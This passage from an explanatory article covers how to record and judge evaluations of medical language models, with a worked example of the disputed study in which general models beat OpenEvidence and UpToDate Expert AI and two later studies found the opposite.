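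Changing one condition at a time also helps. Warner and colleagues ran most of the multiple-choice tests in Medmarks three times, once with the answer options in their original order and twice with them shuffled. On M-ARC, a small benchmark, the gap between Grok 4's best and worst scores was 11 percentage points. When they reran the benchmark with the order fixed, the gap fell to 2 points. The order of the options therefore probably affected the scores more than the random choice of tokens did, although a few runs on a small benchmark give only a rough estimate.

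### The record to publish

Verma distinguishes three kinds of reproducibility: the same average within a stated margin, the same result on the task within a set tolerance, and identical text. The first is enough for most comparisons between models. Identical text is needed mainly to trace a fault, and it requires recording far more detail about hardware and software. For any of the three, the team should write the record before the run, because someone who reconstructs it later may miss the setting that changed the score.

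| Entry | What to include |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact identifier and version, and any compression |
| Dates | First and last day of testing |
| Interface | App, API or own computers; the engine and its version; for an app, the country and type of account |
| Prompts | The full text as sent, including the system prompt and the order of answer options |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning level, length limit, web search, memory and number of runs |
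| Raw outputs | Every reply, including refusals, errors and replies cut short |
| Grader | Identifier, version, prompt, settings and each verdict |
| Scoring code | The program that extracts answers and calculates the score, with the benchmark's version number |
| Individual ratings | Each clinician's original scores, under a code instead of a name |

Settings that look trivial can greatly change a model's score. Verma gave a model 1,319 mathematics problems and changed only the maximum length of its replies. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Few teams would set a limit of eight, but even at 256 tokens the model scored only 51.55%, because the limit cut off 59% of its replies. In Medmarks, which allows about 32,000 tokens, one model still reached the limit 13% of the time. Teams should therefore report how many replies reached the limit.

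Publishing a model's raw replies lets others check the scoring. Verma scored one fixed set of replies with three programs that looked for the final answer in different ways, and the results ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. Without the replies, readers couldn't tell whether a low score came from the model or from the program that read its answers.

### When the data are private or under copyright

A hospital can't post its patients' notes online, and a journal may not allow anyone to republish its images. The team running the evaluation can still publish its code, settings, scores, and prompts with the case text removed. It needs to check the raw outputs before releasing them, because models often repeat details from the case. If it can't release the outputs, it can list each case by a code and publish whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

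Controlled access lets other researchers use the cases themselves. *MIMIC-Ext-MIMIC-CXR-VQA* (Bae, Kyung and colleagues, 2024) provides questions about chest X-rays through PhysioNet, a research archive, to approved users only. The set has a version number and a permanent identifier, so two teams can confirm that they used the same one. Shyr and colleagues point researchers to a US government database where they can apply for de-identified data from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network. A deposit of this kind should also include the case summaries as the models received them, because an exact rerun needs that text.

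Another solution is to score the open part of a benchmark separately. *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (2025) has 87 tasks, and its maintainers run a second leaderboard that uses only the freely accessible datasets. For each task on the full leaderboard, *BRIDGE* provides five completed examples, which show outsiders the task's format but are far too few for them to check a score.

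For copyrighted material, the team can list the source of each case, such as the journal, issue and figure number, and publish a program that assembles the prompts from a licensed copy. The team can also publish a hash of each prompt, which is a short code calculated from the text. If another team's prompt has the same hash, the two prompts are almost certainly identical.

Restricted data limit how fully another team can repeat an evaluation. In June 2026, researchers who reran a *Nature Medicine* stress test on newer models could use only its public data. A partial rerun like this allows a fair comparison with the older models only if their results on the same public cases are available. If the new scores were compared with an average for the full test, the difference could reflect the change in cases as well as the change in models.

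### Suites built for rerunning

Some teams now package benchmarks so that others can run them with little work. Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests, includes *VQA-RAD*, a set of questions about radiology images. The package fixes the 451 test questions, the answer format and the marking method. A program checks yes-or-no answers for an exact match, and a grader model judges the rest. Two teams therefore still need to use the same grader to get comparable scores.

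Medmarks does this on a larger scale. Warner and colleagues published the code for all 30 of its benchmarks and ran 61 models in 71 configurations. They kept each benchmark's original prompt where one existed and otherwise took one from a widely used public collection or wrote their own. They used the sampling settings that each model's developer recommended, so the settings differ between models and anyone repeating the evaluation needs the full list. They describe the MedHELM suite, by contrast, as relying largely on restricted data, which prevents outsiders from repeating it in full. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* presents that suite as a framework that others can extend, so a hospital could still apply the method to its own records.

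Open code doesn't make every Medmarks result repeatable. The team ran the open models on its own servers, and anyone with similar hardware can do the same. It accessed the commercial models through online services, using a mixture of services in two cases, and those models may change or disappear.

The suite also changes. Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks* describes 20 benchmarks and 46 models, while the May 2026 paper describes 30 and 61. Medmarks ranks models by win rate, which depends on the other models in the comparison, so a model's win rate can change even when its own scores stay the same. The paper gives the medical model AntAngelMed a win rate of 0.489 in one place and 0.552 in another, perhaps because the two calculations used different sets of models. Citations of results from a growing suite should therefore include the suite's version and the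 model's score on each benchmark, as well as its overall rank.

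## Judging a published evaluation, with a worked example

Most people who read an evaluation will never rerun it, even if everything they would need is public. They have to decide from the paper how much to trust the headline result. Several groups have published checklists that can help.

### What the checklists ask

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents MedCheck, a list of 46 criteria for medical benchmarks. The criteria cover five phases of a benchmark's life: design, data, technical set-up, validation, and documentation and upkeep. They include whether medical experts helped develop the benchmark, whether its sources are traceable and whether it tests a model's ability to express uncertainty.

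Chen and colleagues applied the list to 56 benchmarks and found these weaknesses:

| Weakness | Benchmarks out of 56 |
|---|---|
| Did not address contamination | 49 (88%) |
| Data not diverse or representative enough | 37 (66%) |
| No clear data audit or expert review | 31 (55%) |
| No alignment with a formal medical standard | 28 (50%) |
| No attention to safety and fairness in the design | 25 (45%) |
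| Measured a single quality, such as accuracy | 19 (34%) |

Some of these faults are more serious than others. Contamination and unreviewed data can change a score directly, but leaving out ICD, the international coding system for diagnoses, matters little in a benchmark of patients' messages.

The scoring also involved less expertise than the subject calls for. A language model read each benchmark's paper and documentation and proposed a score of 0, 1 or 2 for every criterion. Three natural language processing researchers with experience in clinical informatics then reviewed and adjusted those scores, which may have anchored their judgement. The researchers relied on public material, so the percentages are better evidence of what benchmark teams document than of what they do. A team that had checked for contamination without writing about it would probably count among the 49.

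One criterion is whether the reference answers are accurate and validated, which nobody can establish by reading a paper. The test cases in MedCalc-Bench had been reviewed by hand, yet about a fifth of the labels were probably still wrong. Another criterion is whether qualified medical experts took part, but it doesn't cover how many there were or how far they agreed.

TRIPOD-LLM, CHART and STARD-AI are guidelines on what researchers should report. TRIPOD-LLM covers studies that develop or evaluate language models in healthcare, CHART covers studies of chatbots that give health advice, and STARD-AI covers studies of how accurately AI systems diagnose. Researchers should report details such as the model's version, the source of the data and how they judged the answers. Readers need this information, but a study can report its methods fully even if they are poor. For example, a team that used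 one OpenAI model to grade another on an OpenAI benchmark could still comply by reporting it.

MedCheck assesses the quality of such choices only for the benchmark itself, not for a comparison that someone later makes with it. If a team tested one company's model five months after another's, the benchmark could still get a perfect MedCheck score despite this problem with the comparison. A dispute that began in June 2026 centres on choices of this kind.

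### The comparison of general models with clinical tools

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), a team led from NYU Langone Health in New York, posted a first version of their study in December 2025. *Nature Medicine* published the final version on 12 June 2026 as *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. The study compared three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, with two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the latter from the publisher Wolters Kluwer. Such tools are also language models, but they usually search guidelines and journal articles before answering.

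The journal also released the reviewers' reports and the team's replies as a *Peer Review File*, which describes three tests:

1. The systems answered 500 randomly chosen MedQA questions. GPT-4.1 extracted each final answer and compared it with the key. A simple program did the extraction in parallel, and the team checked by hand wherever the two disagreed.
2. The systems replied to 500 randomly chosen HealthBench conversations, each consisting of a single message. Three language models scored the replies by majority vote.
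3. The systems answered 100 queries that clinicians had put to NYU Langone's internal version of GPT during routine care. Twelve US physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three of the twelve, chosen at random, scored each answer.

The third test included a sixth system, the AI Overviews that Google shows with its search results. With 100 queries, six systems and three physicians per answer, it produced 1,800 sets of scores. Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, reports that both clinical tools trailed the general models on all three tests.

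### What changed during peer review

The version the team submitted in December 2025 had no physicians' ratings. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had created HealthBench, that an OpenAI model was its only grader and that another OpenAI model was among the top performers. The reviewer also pointed out that both benchmarks were public, so the models might have trained on them. The journal's editor asked the team to deal with contamination and add a blinded evaluation by clinicians.

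| | First submission | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| General models | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| HealthBench grader | GPT-4.1 | Majority of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Physicians' ratings | None | Twelve physicians, 100 clinicians' queries |
| Statistical comparison | General models as a group against clinical tools as a group | Each system against each other system |

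Dropping the grouped comparison was sensible, because two products cannot represent all clinical AI. The new grading panel was only a partial solution. It consisted of the three general models under test, so each helped grade its own replies, while neither clinical tool was on the panel. Given the risk of self-preference, a panel of models from developers with no system in the comparison would have been safer. The reviewer raised this again in the second round, and the team agreed to call the physicians' ratings its primary evidence and HealthBench supplementary.

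The revision also made the first two tests less fair in one respect. The team replaced the general models with newer versions and tested them in February 2026, but kept at least some of the clinical tools' MedQA and HealthBench answers from September to November 2025. The general models could therefore have had up to five months' more development. The team tested all the systems on the clinicians' queries in February, which is another reason to give that test the most weight.

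The team still accessed the two kinds of product differently. It sent questions to the general models through their APIs, with web search on, but had to type them into the clinical tools' websites by hand because it had no API for them. A website can add hidden instructions or shorten an answer. The team argues that hospitals can and often do use general models through APIs, whereas the clinical tools were available only through their websites. The comparison is therefore relevant to a hospital choosing between the products as they were then sold, but it can't show which underlying technology is better.

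### How the physicians could disagree on answers and agree on a ranking

In the physicians' results, every statistically significant difference was between one of the three general models and one of the other three systems.

| System | Average score, 1 to 4 | Queries refused | Faults in physicians' notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% | 19 |
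| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% | 33 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% | 52 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% | 20 |

The last column comes from 101 optional notes that physicians attached to low scores. After a reviewer asked for an error analysis, the team sorted the notes by type of fault, leaving out refusals.

Agreement on single answers was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10 to 0.20. The team points out that 89% to 95% of paired scores were within one point of each other, but this is likely even by chance when nearly all scores are high. If two physicians scored at random, giving 60% fours, 30% threes, 8% twos and 2% ones, their average would be 3.48, close to the real averages, and their scores would be within one point of each other about 87% of the time.

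Agreement on the ranking of the six systems was much better. The team measured it with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the raters rank the systems identically and close to 0 if their rankings are unrelated:

W = 12 × *S* / (*m*² × (*n*³ − *n*))

Here *m* is the number of raters and *n* the number of systems. To find *S*, the analyst adds up each system's ranks, subtracts the average total from each total, squares the differences and adds them together. If all twelve physicians gave the same ranking, the totals would be 12, 24, 36, 48, 60 and 72, *S* would be 2,520 and W would be 1. The study's W was 0.651, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.62 between two physicians' rankings.

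The two results are compatible because each physician's ranking is based on about 150 answers, or roughly 25 per system, so much of the error in individual scores averages out.

W can be high even when physicians agree only that one group of systems is better than another. Suppose every physician ranked the three general models above the three other systems but ordered each group at random. W would still average about 0.79, higher than the real figure. The physicians' agreement therefore supports a difference between the two groups, but it doesn't show that Gemini is better than Claude, or OpenEvidence better than UpToDate. The most direct evidence for the group difference is the team's report that all twelve physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

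The refusals make UpToDate's score hard to interpret. If physicians gave each refusal a 1 for every quality, the tool's average on the queries it answered would be (3.17 − 0.19) / 0.81 = 3.68, about as high as Gemini's. If the team left refusals out of the average, 3.17 would be the average for the answers alone. The notes fit the first explanation better, because physicians recorded about as many faults in UpToDate's answers as in GPT-5.2's and Claude's. But physicians did not have to write notes, so this is weak evidence. Refusing a fifth of queries makes a tool less useful to a busy doctor, but it is a different failing from giving bad answers.

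OpenEvidence was weak in a different area, clarity, where it scored only 2.84. Physicians' notes described 18 answers across all six systems as disorganised or hard to follow, and 13 of them were OpenEvidence's. If the overall score is a plain average of the four qualities, its other three scores averaged about 3.37, so presentation may account for a good part of its deficit. But the notes also recorded 12 omissions of safety-critical information by OpenEvidence, compared with two to four for each general model.

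The study found no significant difference between the systems in harmful or invented content, but this is weak evidence that they are equally safe, because 100 queries are too few to compare rare failures. The team reports high agreement on which answers were harmful, at 0.86 on a statistic called PABAK. For yes-or-no judgements, PABAK is the same as Randolph's kappa, which does not adjust for how rare harm is, so two physicians who each flagged a random 3.6% of answers would also score about 0.86.

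### The companies' objections

OpenEvidence and UpToDate both rejected the study's conclusions, and some of their objections are stronger than others.

**Contamination.** Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, told Palmer that the study compared models that had the test answers in their training data with one whose makers had chosen to leave them out. The study has no evidence about what any of the systems trained on. The team accepts that contamination is possible for MedQA and HealthBench, but replies that the clinicians' queries used in the third test were never public, which answers the objection for that test only. OpenEvidence nevertheless promoted its own perfect score on MedQA in September, as Bruce reported.

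Kucharski quotes a post in which OpenEvidence described losing 20% on one HealthBench item for not using a particular email header. This example illustrates how a rubric can penalise a clinically sound reply, but it can't show how often this happens. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer at Wolters Kluwer Health, which owns UpToDate, added that automated graders tend to favour models that resemble them. The study did not check its graders against physicians on HealthBench, so it cannot rule out this bias.

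**The choice of queries.** OpenEvidence also complained that the team had not clearly explained how it chose the 100 queries. The team describes them as a sample of anonymous queries to NYU Langone's GPT. Even a random sample from that source could favour general models, because clinicians may take different questions to a GPT-based chatbot than to a medical reference tool. The team added this test after seeing the results of the first two. Blinding kept the team's expectations from influencing the physicians' scores, but they could still have influenced which queries the team chose.

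In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak (2026) quotes UpToDate's complaint that the sample was "non-reproducible" and lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard. The researchers published their scoring guide and some sample questions, but not the full set, so outsiders can't check the scores. The complaint about the reference standard is partly right. The physicians judged each answer directly instead of comparing it with an agreed reference answer, and the researchers did not report matching physicians to queries in their own specialty. A fluent answer with a subtle error could therefore have scored well. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that general models' conversational style would help them in ratings like these.

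**The alleged conflict of interest.** According to Spichak, OpenEvidence claimed that the authors had asked for access to its API to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company declined. The company called on *Nature Medicine* to retract the paper. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as the institution and journal required. He declined to comment further.

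The allegation remains unproven because outsiders can't check a private exchange between a company and a research group. If it were true, readers should have been told. It would not by itself explain the scores, since the physicians did not know whose answers they were reading. It would matter more for decisions the team made without blinding, such as which queries to use and how to word the conclusions.

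### Two later studies with the opposite result

According to Palmer, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers three days after the paper came out and proposed a new comparison. The result was *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, in which 149 physicians compared pairs of answers. Its main measure is the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence had a win difference of +24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were close to zero, and GPT-5.5 was at −21.1.

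OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, carried it out and paid the physicians, as the paper discloses. None of the authors is affiliated with the company, and a statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Recruitment is a larger concern, because OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. Physicians who respond to a company's email may think better of its product than those who don't. The researchers checked for part of this bias by comparing physicians with and without an OpenEvidence account. The tool's win difference for accuracy was +33.8 among account holders and +22.6 among the others, so familiarity may have increased its lead but does not explain all of it.

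Length also affected the ratings. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. Its win difference for completeness was −41.4 when its answer was shorter and +29.2 when it was longer. A reviewer of the NYU study suggested matching the length or format of answers across systems, but the team declined because length and layout are part of what a clinician gets. Both choices are defensible, but matching would have measured something different, namely how the systems compare when length or format is held constant.

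The source of the queries can explain at most part of the opposite results. Each study drew queries from users of one of the competing systems, but the second study also used 187 HealthBench questions. OpenEvidence led on those too, by 14.1 points for accuracy, although it had trailed on HealthBench in the NYU study. At least part of the difference on that benchmark must have another cause, such as the use of physicians' preferences instead of rubrics, newer versions of the systems, or access to OpenEvidence through an API.

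The second study also tested the three general models as graders, using the same pairs of answers that the physicians judged. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and a panel of all three models produced rankings that were almost unrelated to the physicians' (an average correlation of −0.07). Yet the models generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best. So a general model used as a grader doesn't always prefer general models, although choosing between two answers is a different task from applying HealthBench's rubrics.

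The other study is the July 2026 version of NOHARM, the safety benchmark built from Stanford's electronic consultations. Wu and colleagues tested 20 general and specialist language models and four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence but not UpToDate. Palmer reports that the clinical tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. Differences among the four clinical tools were not statistically significant.

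NOHARM also bears on the dispute over access. Wu and colleagues tested some products both by hand and through an API, and the manual result was lower every time. They ran the two tests on different dates, so product updates could explain some of the gap, but the finding makes it more likely that the NYU team's manual testing underestimated the clinical tools' performance.

| Study | Questions | Who judged the answers | Access to clinical tools | Ahead |
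|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU study, third test | 100 queries to NYU's internal GPT | 12 physicians, scoring one answer at a time | Website | General models |
| *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* | 620 queries to OpenEvidence | 149 physicians, comparing two answers | API | OpenEvidence |
| Wu and colleagues | 100 Stanford consultations and 1,000 variants | Automated grader, using specialists' ratings of each action | API | Clinical tools |

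NOHARM has the most neutral source of questions of the three, because none came from users of a competing system. But it measures something narrower than overall quality. Replies must give a complete management plan and are penalised for every important omission, and the grader often counts an action as missing if the reply only implies it. A tool designed to give thorough advice will do well under these rules, but a doctor with a quick question about a drug dose may prefer a short reply.

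### Which claims the data support

The NYU study is good evidence that, in February 2026, twelve physicians preferred the three general models' answers to those of OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on 100 queries that clinicians had put to one hospital's GPT. The gap was roughly 0.3 to 0.45 points on a four-point scale. Refusals may explain much of the gap for UpToDate.

The claim that general models do better on MedQA and HealthBench is weaker because the systems were tested on different dates, both benchmarks were public, and the general models graded their own HealthBench replies. The published scores may well be correct as calculated.

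The data are too narrow to show that general models give clinicians better answers than specialist tools do. The two later studies, which used different questions and newer versions of some systems, had results that favored specialist tools. But neither proves that specialist tools are better, since one relied on OpenEvidence for data collection and the other mainly measured safety and completeness.

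The study also can't show why the general models did better. The published paper suggests that scale and general reasoning may matter more than medical specialisation for some tasks, but its authors acknowledge that they do not know how the commercial tools work. To test the suggestion, a team would need to run the same underlying model with and without medical training or a literature search.

### Questions to ask of any evaluation

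The questions below start with what the paper claims, because a reader who knows exactly what that is can often skip some of the later questions.

1. **What is the claim, and which systems does it cover?** Look for exact versions and test dates, and check whether the conclusion extends to products that nobody tested.
2. **Where did the cases come from?** Ask whether any system could have trained on them, and whether they came from one competitor's users.
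3. **Who decided what counts as a good answer?** Check the clinicians' specialties, their number and whether they knew which system they were judging.
4. **Did they agree on the thing being claimed?** Agreement on a ranking cannot show that a particular answer was dangerous.
5. **If a model did the grading, who checked it?** The check should involve clinicians and cover every system, especially if the grader is also a competitor.
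6. **How many independent cases support the main result?** Count patients or queries, and leave out repeated runs, variants and extra ratings.
7. **Did every system get the same conditions?** Compare access, web search, instructions and the treatment of refusals.
8. **Who paid, who collected the data, and what can outsiders check?** A financial interest is a reason to look harder at the choices that nobody blinded, and published answers and ratings make that possible.
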